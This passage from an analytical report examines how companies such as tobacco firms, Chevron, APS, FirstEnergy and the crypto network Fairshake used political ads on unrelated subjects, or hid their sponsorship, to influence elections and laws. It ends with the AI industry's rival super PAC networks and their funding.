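Unlike the claims for Proposition 188, the argument about the constitution was accurate. A voter could want a higher cigarette tax and still think it belonged in an ordinary law. In 2020 about two-thirds of Oregon voters approved an ordinary law that raised the tax by $2 a pack. The form of Measure 50 may therefore have mattered to voters, though opinion could also have shifted in the 13 years between the votes.

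In 2012, Californians voted on a tax of $1 a pack to fund cancer research. The anti-smoking group ASH reports in *California Tobacco Tax Referendum* that polls had shown broad support a few weeks before the vote. Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds then spent $47 million on ads suggesting that the money would fund a huge bureaucracy, and the measure narrowly lost. ASH attributes the defeat to the ads. They could easily have decided such a close vote, but support for ballot measures often falls as election day approaches, so the ads may not have caused the whole decline.

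### The McCain bill and a reported promise to senators

The tobacco industry's 1998 campaign in Congress was closer to electoral politics. John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, sponsored a bill to raise cigarette prices by $1.10 a pack over five years, give the FDA authority over nicotine and penalise companies if teenage smoking did not fall enough. Tobacco companies had accepted a milder national deal in 1997 that would have protected them from many lawsuits, but they wanted to defeat McCain's bill.

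In 1998, tobacco companies spent about $40 million over a few months on ads against Senator John McCain's tobacco bill. They presented it as a huge tax on working people that would create new federal bureaucracies and a black market in cigarettes, and they said little in defence of smoking. On June 17, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died. In November the companies settled with 46 states. The FDA did not get authority over tobacco until 2009.

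These ads reframed the tobacco bill, but viewers could tell the bill was their subject. Mitch McConnell, who then ran the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, reportedly told colleagues in a closed meeting before the vote that the industry would advertise in support of senators who helped defeat the bill. Such ads would have been about the senators and could have discussed any subject that made them popular at home. If the report is accurate, the industry was offering election help in connection with a specific vote.

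It's hard to know how much the promise mattered. Most Republicans already disliked the tax increase, and senators had loaded the bill with amendments on tax cuts and illegal drugs that made it harder to pass. A senator who voted no may have agreed with the ads, worried about voters who had seen them, or wanted ads of his own.

### Chevron's defeat in Richmond

Chevron runs a large oil refinery in Richmond, California, a city of a little over 100,000 people near San Francisco. After a fire there in August 2012, thousands of residents sought medical care, and the city sued the company a year later. Progressive members of the city council wanted Chevron to pay more and to face tighter oversight. In the 2014 city elections, Chevron wanted a mayor and council who would be easier to deal with.

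Chevron spent about $3 million, nearly $30 for every resident of Richmond, California, mostly through a committee called Moving Forward. The committee supported Nat Bates for mayor and a slate of council candidates. Its mailers and billboards praised these candidates' records and attacked their opponents, criticizing the outgoing mayor, Gayle McLaughlin, for her travel. They did not ask voters to be more lenient toward Chevron's refinery. This was proxy-issue campaigning in the strict sense, although Chevron's role was public because California required the committee's ads to name it as a major funder.

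Every candidate on Chevron's slate lost. Tom Butt, a councilman with a far smaller budget, became mayor, and McLaughlin and two allies won council seats. In 2018 Chevron settled the city's lawsuit over the fire for $5 million. By 2024 the mayor was Eduardo Martinez, one of the candidates Chevron had tried to defeat in 2014. That year the council put an oil refining tax on the ballot, then withdrew it when Chevron agreed to pay the city $550 million over ten years.

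Chevron's defeat in Richmond shows that money and an unrelated message are not always enough. The refinery was probably too prominent for the tactic to work well. Residents could see it and many remembered the fire, so they knew who Chevron was when its name appeared on a mailer. The press also made the company's spending a major subject of the race. But a single defeat is limited evidence. In 2012, only three months after the fire, Chevron had spent about $1.2 million in Richmond, and two candidates it supported had won.

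### A utility and its own regulators

Arizonans elect the five members of the Corporation Commission, which sets electricity rates. Besley and Coate's comparison of states suggests such elections should favour consumers. In 2014, Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility, found another way to gain influence as it sought higher rates and lower payments to customers who sold power from rooftop solar panels.

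Two nonprofits spent about $3.2 million on the commission races. They supported two Republicans, Tom Forese and Doug Little, and attacked their rivals in the primary and the general election. Neither group told the public that the money came from APS, which refused for years to confirm or deny it. In March 2019, APS's parent company, Pinnacle West, disclosed under subpoena from the commission that it had given $10.7 million to political groups in 2014, including those two.

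Forese and Little both won. In December 2016 the commission voted to stop crediting new solar customers at the full retail price for their surplus power. In August 2017 it approved a rate increase worth about $95 million a year to APS. Arizona's commissioners were sympathetic to utilities before 2014, so APS might have got some of this even if other Republicans had won those seats.

The APS case only partly fits proxy-issue campaigning. A race for utility regulator leaves less room for unrelated subjects than one for Congress, and candidates for the commission do talk about energy. APS mainly hid its own identity. People who saw an attack ad did not know that it came from the company the winner would regulate, which was arguably the most useful fact about the ad. When a race covers few issues, a sponsor may have to hide its identity because it can't as easily campaign on an unrelated subject.

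### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

The Ohio utility FirstEnergy wanted more than $1 billion in subsidies for its former nuclear plants in the state, as Kowalski reports in *Supreme Court won’t hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. To get them, it turned to Larry Householder, a Republican who was trying to become speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. House members choose the speaker, who has great influence over which bills they vote on. Prosecutors said the company secretly paid about $60 million to help elect Householder's allies, make him speaker, pass the subsidies and block their repeal, according to Particle.news' *Supreme Court Declines Householder Appeal in Ohio $60 Million Bribery Case*.

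Much of the money went through Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that Householder secretly controlled. In the 2018 elections, it helped pay for ads promoting his allies and attacking their opponents. Voters could not have judged those candidates on House Bill 6, the law that contained the subsidy, because it was not introduced until April 2019. They chose representatives on ordinary issues, those representatives helped make Householder speaker, and he pushed the bill. At first, FirstEnergy's allies only had to support Householder and did not have to campaign for the subsidy among their colleagues.

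Only a small part of the $60 million went into the 2018 races. The largest share, about $38 million, paid for a 2019 campaign against a petition for a referendum on the new law. The campaign ran ads claiming that the Chinese government was trying to take over Ohio's power grid. The dispute was still over an energy law, but the ads reframed it around an alarming new subject and hid their sponsor.

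Householder's allies won enough seats to make him a contender, and he became speaker in January 2019. Governor Mike DeWine signed House Bill 6 that July, and the referendum never reached the ballot. The law also greatly weakened Ohio's clean energy standards and subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s. Lawmakers revoked the nuclear subsidies in 2021, but Kowalski reports that the law still cost utility customers about half a billion dollars.

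The 2018 ads helped give Householder a base, but he still had to make deals in the legislature. He won the speakership with 52 votes, 26 from Republicans and 26 from Democrats, whom he had not recruited as candidates. House Bill 6 also needed some Democratic votes.

### The cases compared

In the table, a sponsor counts as hidden if an ordinary voter or legislator could not have identified it at the time. The last three cases are the only ones in which a company tried to elect candidates.

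| Case | Hidden sponsor? | Unrelated message? | Election won? | Law obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 188, 1994 | At first | No; it misdescribed the measure | No | None |
| Get Government Off Our Back, 1994–95 | Yes | Yes, regulation in general | No election | None clearly due to it |
| McCain bill, 1998 | No | Partly, taxes and big government | No election | Bill blocked |
| Measure 50, 2007 | No | Partly, the state constitution | Yes | Tax increase blocked |
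| Chevron in Richmond, 2014 | No | Mostly | No | None |
| APS in Arizona, 2014 | Yes, until 2019 | Partly | Yes | Higher rates, lower solar credits |
| FirstEnergy in Ohio, 2018–19 | Yes, until 2020 | Yes | Yes | House Bill 6, partly repealed in 2021 |

The tobacco industry won most clearly when it only had to block a proposal. To defeat Measure 50, the companies needed people to vote no for any reason, and different voters could have different reasons. Proposition 188 required Californians to approve a new law, so opponents could criticize its specific provisions. An official elected with a company's help can block a bill one year and sponsor one the next, which may be why a regulated industry would take on the extra trouble and expense of an election.

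Reframing also leaves voters with more control. Oregonians who felt misled about Measure 50 could later approve a different tobacco tax, and they did. In Ohio, voters who felt misled about a state representative had to wait for the next election, and even then they could not vote on energy separately from other issues.

Among the three cases with candidates, the two hidden sponsors won and the visible one lost. Three cases are too few to show that concealment made the difference, and the companies' results in other years are evidence against it. Chevron had some success in Richmond in 2012. Pinnacle West spent about $4 million openly on the Arizona commission in 2016, and the Republicans it supported won. Arizona voters were then electing Republicans to the commission fairly reliably, which could explain both of the company's victories.

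These cases are also not a fair sample. People know about APS because regulators issued subpoenas, and about FirstEnergy because federal agents investigated it. Other companies may have hidden their role without anyone finding out, whether or not their campaigns succeeded, so these cases can show how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds.

The AI networks resemble Chevron in that their main funders are publicly known. Federal reports show the main donors to their super PACs, as they do for the crypto network Fairshake. Like FirstEnergy, the AI networks advertise mostly on unrelated subjects. No case in the table involves a race for Congress with both publicly known main funders and advertising mostly on unrelated subjects.

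### Where bribery explains the result

House Bill 6 is the most dramatic success in the table, but it is the weakest evidence that advertising on other subjects can win a law, because FirstEnergy admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that it had bribed Householder. He spent some of the money on himself, including on credit card debts and repairs to a house in Florida. In March 2023 a federal jury convicted him and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the Ohio Republican Party, of a racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison.

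A group that elects people who already agree with it does not need to bargain for their support. In Ohio, a legislator took money in exchange for pushing House Bill 6, which gave him a reason to push it whatever the ads were about. The 2018 ads mattered because they helped him become powerful enough to be worth bribing. Nobody can separate the effects of the ads and the bribe precisely, but the bribe is the best explanation of why the bill became his priority.

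A donation to a political nonprofit can be lawful or part of a crime, depending on what the parties agreed. Since *McCormick v. United States* (1991), prosecutors who charge a campaign contribution as extortion have had to prove that the official took it in return for an explicit promise about an official act. Householder and Borges argued to the Supreme Court that Householder had merely carried out a campaign promise to FirstEnergy, and that the First Amendment protected his doing so. The Justice Department replied that the amendment does not protect trading money for political favours. Householder also wanted the justices to revisit a decades-old decision on how specific the evidence of a corrupt agreement must be, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Review Ex-Ohio House Speaker’s RICO Case* (2026).

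The Court refused to hear the case on April 27, 2026, without giving a reason. The refusal only left in place a unanimous ruling by a federal appeals court, although AP (2026) reported it as upholding the convictions. The Court did not settle when supporting a politician who shares a company's views becomes buying his vote.

Householder's appeals are over. ProPublica reported in 2026 that he was serving his sentence and seeking a pardon. On December 3 President Trump granted clemency to 63 people, and the White House did not immediately publish a full list, according to ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026).

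The case against the people who allegedly paid the bribes is moving more slowly. The state trial of two former FirstEnergy executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, ended in a hung jury in March 2026. Prosecutors had obtained a new indictment by early June (ABC News, *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme*, 2026). The retrial was moved from September to January 2027, and the two candidates for Ohio attorney general disagreed sharply about it during their campaign (Wilkinson, *House Bill 6 bribery case is driving this year's Ohio AG race*, 2026). Jones and Dowling also face a separate federal case.

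House Bill 6 has itself become a subject of campaign ads. In Ohio's 2026 Senate race, Democrats ran ads linking the Republican senator Jon Husted to the scandal. In *Ohio Democratic Ads Connect Husted to Bribery Scandal*, Robertson (2026) confirmed that Husted had backed the law and that FirstEnergy had supported his campaigns. But nobody has charged him with or accused him of wrongdoing in the case, and she warned that the ads might make viewers think otherwise. Seven years after the subsidy passed, Ohioans could finally consider it when choosing a candidate, but only because a federal investigation had exposed who paid to get it passed.

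## Fairshake and the crypto laws of 2025

The AI networks most closely followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry. Companies that issue or trade digital assets such as Bitcoin wanted lighter and more predictable federal rules. In 2024 their network, Fairshake, spent heavily on congressional races, with ads about subjects other than crypto, and in 2025 Congress passed the first major federal crypto law. Both supporters and critics have credited this spending for the law. It probably helped, but the vote counts suggest that the law would have passed without the seats Fairshake may have won.

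### A crypto fortune and pandemic prevention

Protect Our Future, a super PAC, was a forerunner of Fairshake. It started in January 2022 and said it would "help elect candidates who will be champions for pandemic prevention", according to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the crypto exchange FTX, gave about $23 million of the $28 million it had raised by the end of June. It had spent $24.2 million by mid-August, almost all of it supporting candidates in Democratic primaries, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022).

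About $10.5 million went to support Carrick Flynn, who had worked on pandemic preparedness and was running for a new House seat in Oregon. The group's tagline was "Progress. Not Politics". The Portland newspaper Willamette Week suggested in *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat* (2022) that this might be misdirection, because Bankman-Fried also wanted to influence crypto regulation. Days before the primary, the group spent $813,000 on its first attack ad in any race, which targeted the state legislator Andrea Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022). Salinas beat Flynn by about two to one.

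It's unclear whether this was proxy-issue campaigning. In *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*, a spokesman told The Hill that an interest in preparing for future pandemics connected the candidates. Flynn's career and the platforms of several others fit that account, while opponents of the candidates pointed to crypto as the motive. If Bankman-Fried mainly cared about pandemics, the group was open about its issue.

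His other political giving is more suspect. According to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*, prosecutors alleged that he had steered tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to buy influence over crypto regulation. They later dropped the campaign finance charge, so no court tested the allegation. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its collapse made crypto money embarrassing for politicians for a while.

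### Fairshake's donors and affiliates

Fairshake registered with the FEC in 2023. By the end of 2024, its largest donors included the crypto exchange Coinbase (about $93 million), Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders (about $67 million), and the payment technology company Ripple ($45 million). Andreessen Horowitz later gave heavily to Leading the Future.

Within the network, Defend American Jobs supported Republicans, Protect Progress supported Democrats, and Fairshake itself paid for most of the attacks. None of the three names refers to crypto. FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake* quotes the committee's stated aim of supporting candidates who would make the United States home to "innovators building the next generation of the internet". Fairshake shared a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, with a nonprofit called the Cedar Innovation Foundation. Vlasto later helped run Leading the Future.

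Fairshake, the network's lead committee, took in about $260 million in 2023 and 2024, including money it raised after the 2024 election for the 2026 elections. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) puts the industry's 2024 election spending at $134 million. Fairshake's network spent nearly twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

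The network also chose its races carefully, which makes its record of wins hard to interpret. According to Mueller, AIPAC's employees or committees also spent money in 61 of the 65 races it entered. Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told her that it often followed AIPAC, and one said that it wanted headlines from races it expected to win. A Fairshake spokesman called this "all BS". AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, so some overlap was inevitable.

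Mueller found the biggest differences between the two groups in the Senate races in Ohio, Arizona, Michigan and California. Fairshake's network spent about $70 million on those four, more than half of its total. These races are therefore better places to look for an effect of crypto money than the many House races where AIPAC was also active.

### What the ads were about

Axios reviewed 59 of the network's ads that ran between September 1 and October 24, 2024. None mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind it. As Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* describes them, the subjects ranged from border security to the cost of insulin. They varied with the candidate more than with the sponsor:

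| Candidate | Race | Subject of the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (R) | Senate, Ohio | Social Security, his life story |
| Elissa Slotkin (D) | Senate, Michigan | Border security |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | Senate, Arizona | Military service |
| John Curtis (R) | Senate, Utah | China |
| Don Davis (D) | House, North Carolina | Rural internet, border patrol agents |
| Zach Nunn (R) | House, Iowa | Family and child care |

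Matthew Erickson, a political consultant, told Axios that leaving an industry's own cause out of its ads usually indicates "a group that's operating with some sophistication".

Crypto mattered even less to voters then than AI does now. Only 1 percent of voters called crypto their top priority in a later poll that the trade publication CoinDesk commissioned, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry.

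The network did run ads about crypto for people likely to care about it. Before California's March 2024 primary, Fairshake bought social media ads that urged crypto owners to vote against Katie Porter, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a spokesman said the group wanted the state's 8 million crypto owners to know about "her hostility toward the technology". These ads suggest that Fairshake left crypto out of its television ads because it thought other subjects would win more votes, though it may also have wanted to avoid reminding other voters of FTX.

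### Katie Porter's defeat in California

Fairshake spent about $10 million against Porter, a progressive House member who was running for an open Senate seat. Its main video ad had nothing to do with crypto. It attacked her image as an opponent of corporate money by saying she had taken campaign cash from "big banks, big pharma, and big oil", according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter*.

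Porter was an odd target, since she had criticised crypto mining's energy use but had taken no real position on how to regulate the industry. Fairshake reportedly expected her to become an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator and prominent critic of crypto. Her campaign replied that the ads were about "a handful of greedy billionaires rigging an election", not crypto.

In California, all candidates run in one primary, and the top two advance regardless of party. A poll before the vote showed the Democrat Adam Schiff ahead, with Porter and the Republican Steve Garvey narrowly behind him. Schiff and Garvey each won about 32 percent, and Porter finished third with about 15 percent.

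Fairshake got the result it wanted, but its ads probably didn't decide who advanced. Porter finished about 16 points behind Garvey, a Republican. Democrats who abandoned her because of the ads would mostly have gone to Schiff or Barbara Lee, another Democrat, rather than to Garvey. The ads would therefore have had to drive away more voters than Porter kept to account for the whole gap.

Schiff's campaign better explains Porter's loss. He had more money than Porter and ran ads that called Garvey too conservative for California. Those ads helped make Garvey better known among Republicans, whose votes pushed Porter out of the top two. The crypto ads may have lowered her share of the vote, but she would probably have lost without them.

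### Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio

Sherrod Brown was a more obvious target because, as chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, he had stood in the way of the industry's bills. The Cedar Innovation Foundation first ran ads in Ohio urging him to stand up to Gary Gensler, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had been aggressive toward crypto firms. Those ads at least hinted at the sponsor's interest in crypto.

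Defend American Jobs then spent $40.1 million to help Moreno, a former car dealer who had founded a blockchain company. Besides the ads on Social Security and Moreno's life, the industry ran ads on immigration, according to *Mr. Bitcoin Goes to Washington*, a note from the law firm Jenner & Block. None of these ads mentioned that Moreno had worked in the industry paying for them.

Moreno won 50.1 percent to 46.5, by about 206,000 votes. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chairman, later told a crypto conference, "Literally, the [crypto] industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate." He was speaking to potential donors, and the state's partisan swing could explain the result just as well.

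Brown won by about 7 points in 2018, a good year for Democrats. Trump carried Ohio by 8 points in 2020 and by 11 in 2024. Brown lost to Moreno in 2024, but his margin was more than 7 points better than Kamala Harris's against Trump. To win, he needed an unusually large number of voters to choose different parties for president and senator, which few now do.

The defeats of two other Democratic senators support this explanation. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, a polemical but specific account, lists Jon Tester of Montana and Bob Casey of Pennsylvania among those who voted with the crypto industry in May 2024 to repeal an SEC accounting rule. Both lost in November, in states that Trump carried, so a Democratic incumbent could lose that year without opposing the industry.

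The $40 million may still have had an effect. Brown would have won if about 103,000 of Moreno's voters, or 1.8 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. Ads could conceivably have moved that many people, but this was the most expensive Senate race in the country, with heavy advertising on both sides. The money might have decided the Ohio race, but it is unlikely to have decided the one in California.

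### The GENIUS and CLARITY Acts

The new Congress took up two main crypto bills in 2025. The GENIUS Act covers stablecoins, digital assets whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. It requires issuers to hold safe short-term assets so they can pay customers who want their money back. The CLARITY Act, which the industry wanted even more, covers the wider crypto market. It would split oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and give the CFTC the larger role. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports critics' objection that the CFTC is a far smaller regulator.

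The Senate Banking Committee approved the GENIUS Act by 18 votes to 6 in March 2025. *Crypto industry's political spending starts to pay off* (Yaffe-Bellany, 2025) reports that Gallego, a new senator whom Fairshake's network had spent about $10 million to support, broke with the committee's leading Democrat to vote for the bill. In early May, a group of Democrats who had supported the bill blocked it, then negotiated a compromise with Republicans and the White House (Fortune, 2025). The Senate passed that version in June, the House passed it on July 17, and Trump signed it the next day.

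The House also passed the CLARITY Act on July 17. In January 2026 the bill won no Democratic votes in the Senate Agriculture Committee, where Republicans defeated an ethics amendment, according to Fortune (2026). Democrats wanted to stop the president and his family from profiting from an industry he regulates. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill in May, with all 13 Republicans in favor and Democrats opposed 9–2, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

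On September 15, 2026, the CLARITY Act got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to move forward in the full Senate. All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). It still hadn't passed by mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

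The table lists the main votes, with yes votes first. The July 2025 figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Thursday, July 17th, 2025* (2025), and the Senate's GENIUS vote comes from the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help* (2025). Independents are counted with the party they caucus with.

| Vote | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
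| Senate, repeal of SEC accounting rule, May 2024 | 60–38 | 49–0 | 11–38 |
| House, earlier market bill (FIT21), May 2024 | 279–136 | 208–3 | 71–133 |
| Senate, GENIUS, June 2025 | 68–30 | 50–2 | 18–28 |
| House, GENIUS, July 2025 | 308–122 | 206–12 | 102–110 |
| House, CLARITY, July 2025 | 294–134 | 216–0 | 78–134 |
| Senate, motion to take up CLARITY, September 2026 | 49–50 | 49–4 | 0–46 |

### Could the seats Fairshake won have changed the outcome?

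The vote margins limit what Fairshake could have achieved by changing who sat in Congress. Its network entered 65 races, including some for the Senate and some that its candidates lost. Even if all 65 had been House races won because of its money, and every defeated rival would have voted no, the House would still have passed the GENIUS Act by 243 to 187 and the CLARITY Act by 229 to 199 with those rivals in office. In the Senate, GENIUS would have had at least 65 votes without Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin, five more than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

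Even these figures give Fairshake too much credit, as the Michigan race shows. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) reports that Slotkin's opponent, Mike Rogers, had also come to support crypto and was baffled that the network spent $10 million to help her. The seat would probably have gone to someone friendly to the industry either way.

Brown's defeat removed a powerful opponent, but he would have lost his chairmanship even if he had won reelection. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election and would have had a majority without Ohio. Scott would still have become chairman, and according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, he announced in January 2025 that crypto rules were a priority.

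Fairshake could still have influenced the laws without changing who won. New members it supported joined the committees that wrote the GENIUS Act, where they could shape the text before the final vote. Members to whom it gave no support may have voted yes because they feared it would spend against them next.

### A new president and an older coalition

The change of president mattered a great deal. For example, the industry wanted to end an SEC accounting rule that made it costly for banks to hold crypto for their customers. Both chambers voted to repeal the rule in May 2024, but President Biden vetoed the repeal. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, the SEC withdrew the rule without a new vote in Congress.

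Crypto money may have contributed to that change too. Wealthy people and companies in the industry aligned themselves with Trump early in the 2024 campaign, when he changed from a crypto sceptic into a supporter. But their money reached the presidential race through channels other than Fairshake, whose ads about border security in Michigan and child care in Iowa were for congressional candidates.

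The industry also had bipartisan support before the 2024 election. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, voted to repeal the accounting rule, according to Fortune (2024). House Democratic leaders then decided not to urge their members to oppose FIT21, the forerunner of the CLARITY Act, according to a separate Fortune (2024) article. FIT21 won 71 Democratic votes, or 35 percent of the Democrats who voted. The CLARITY Act won 78, or 37 percent, after Fairshake had spent most of its $134 million.

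This is probably the best evidence against a large effect on House Democrats. It isn't conclusive, because the two bills differed and Trump's support may have put some Democrats off the second one. The crypto industry also already had influence in Congress by the May 2024 votes. FTX executives had donated to one in three members in the previous election, and Fairshake had helped make an example of Porter.

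### Direct lobbying and campaign gifts

The industry also pressed legislators directly. In January 2026 Coinbase's chief executive publicly opposed the Senate text of the CLARITY Act. Hours later, Scott postponed the committee meeting at which senators were due to amend it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto industry spent tens of millions influencing now-delayed cryptocurrency regulations*. The objection seems to have influenced his decision, though Coinbase may have got a quicker response because it funds the largest super PAC in the field.

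Companies and executives also gave directly to candidates. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee and introduced the CLARITY Act, had collected $180,500 from crypto donors by July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* (2025). Hill already supported crypto. Such donations may have bought access or rewarded legislators' efforts, but they had little to do with the television ads voters saw.

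The CLARITY Act's failure in September suggests that neither kind of money was enough to overcome a dispute the public could easily understand. The industry's donations were larger than ever by then, and Fairshake's network had $193 million on hand in January. But for Democrats the bill had become partly a vote on the president's business interests. Republicans offered a temporary ethics provision that would expire when Trump left office, and White reports that Angela Alsobrooks, one of the two Democrats who had supported the bill in committee, called it "an unserious offer".

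### What the roll calls show

Comparing members who received crypto money with similar members who didn't would show more about its effect on votes than the overall totals do. This comparison is of little use among Republicans, because every Republican who voted on the CLARITY Act supported it, including those who received nothing. White calls the votes of two new Florida Republicans for both bills an immediate "return on investment", after crypto super PACs spent more than $2 million on their special elections, but their votes on the CLARITY Act were the same as those of Republicans who received no crypto money.

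House Democrats were divided. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed the votes of 212 of them. For each member, they added up crypto donations and supportive ads over three election cycles and subtracted ads against the member. They then estimated how the odds of a yes vote varied with that total, controlling for the member's ideology and the district's shares of Hispanic residents and high-income households.

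Each extra $1,000 was associated with about 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act and 0.1 percent higher odds of voting for the CLARITY Act. For an extra $100,000, the odds were roughly 22 percent and 11 percent higher. For a Democrat with an average chance of voting yes, that chance would rise from 48 to 53 percent on GENIUS and from 37 to 39 percent on CLARITY. The GENIUS result is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the CLARITY result falls just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.051).

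Most members received too little for the money to make much difference at these rates. About a fifth of House Democrats got nothing, and 80 percent got less than $100,000. The estimated effect is much larger for the few who benefited from $1 million or more in ads, but a simple formula is also least reliable for those members.

The study also can't separate influence from selection. Fairshake says it backs candidates who support its legislation, so its money would correlate with yes votes even if it changed nobody's mind. Controlling for ideology helps only partly, because two equally moderate Democrats can have different views on crypto, and the industry will give to the one who agrees with it. The totals run to the end of July 2025, two weeks after the votes, so they could include a little money that rewarded votes already cast.

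Three of the four had used a stronger design in a 2020 study of the Dodd-Frank Act, the bank reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis. They followed Democrats who had voted for the law and found that each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of later voting to weaken it. Because these Democrats had all backed the law at first, it is harder to argue that the donors simply picked people who already agreed with them.

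Researchers could run a similar test for crypto by tracking the Democrats who voted on both FIT21 and the CLARITY Act. If those who gained the crypto industry's support between the two votes switched to yes more often than similar colleagues without it, that would be better evidence of influence. It still wouldn't show that ads on other subjects caused the change, because Ferguson and colleagues combine the ads, which account for about two-thirds of the money in their data, with direct gifts.

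## The AI industry's political networks and what their advertisements said

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake and shares a strategist and a major donor with it. Public First started a few months later, with a similar structure, to counter Leading the Future. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The average is about $1.2 million a seat, but most seats got less because the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores in one Manhattan primary (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

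### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered its lead super PAC in August 2025. The lead committee mainly passes money to affiliates, which buy the ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, found that it had paid out about $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. A late addition, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising in mid-October.

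The affiliates are open about their support for AI on their websites. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, noted in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission have nearly identical mission statements. Each promises to back candidates of its own party who "champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who don't.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. It has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan to preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams. The complaint also cites a WIRED report that Build American AI funded a campaign in which lifestyle influencers promoted the American AI industry.

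Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, describes its goal more mildly. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), he called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the group opposed state laws. He pointed to its support for New York's AI safety law, which the group came to support only after the governor had weakened it.

Leading the Future announced in April that its groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In filings, however, its super PACs reported raising $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, account for $50 million of that, and Greg and Anna Brockman for $25 million.

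The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filings showed a little over $50 million at that point. Build American AI may hold part of the difference. The network also seems to have announced some money before it arrived, as Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February. Koltai and the Campaign Legal Center also put the donations at $125 million, but they apparently count Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under its founders'.

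Leading the Future's super PACs spent $37.6 million on ads and other messages in 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposed Bores. None of it opposed a Republican. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections.

### Public First

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First with Brad Carson in November 2025. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, defends state authority over AI. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a requirement that developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". So both networks accept a national law in principle, but they disagree about how much it must contain before it replaces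 state laws.

Public First's money starts in its nonprofit, Public First Action, which makes its donors harder to trace than those of Leading the Future's super PACs. Koltai found that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. It also gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which passed most of its money to Jobs and Democracy. The donors listed for Jobs and Democracy are therefore mostly other parts of the same network.

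Public First Action announced on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $60 million came from other donors, most of them unknown to the public. Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to one of the super PACs, which had to disclose it.

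Anthropic gave the nonprofit another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts are for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence any federal, state or local election. Many people had assumed the first gift would pay for campaign ads until an Anthropic spokesperson described the restriction in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

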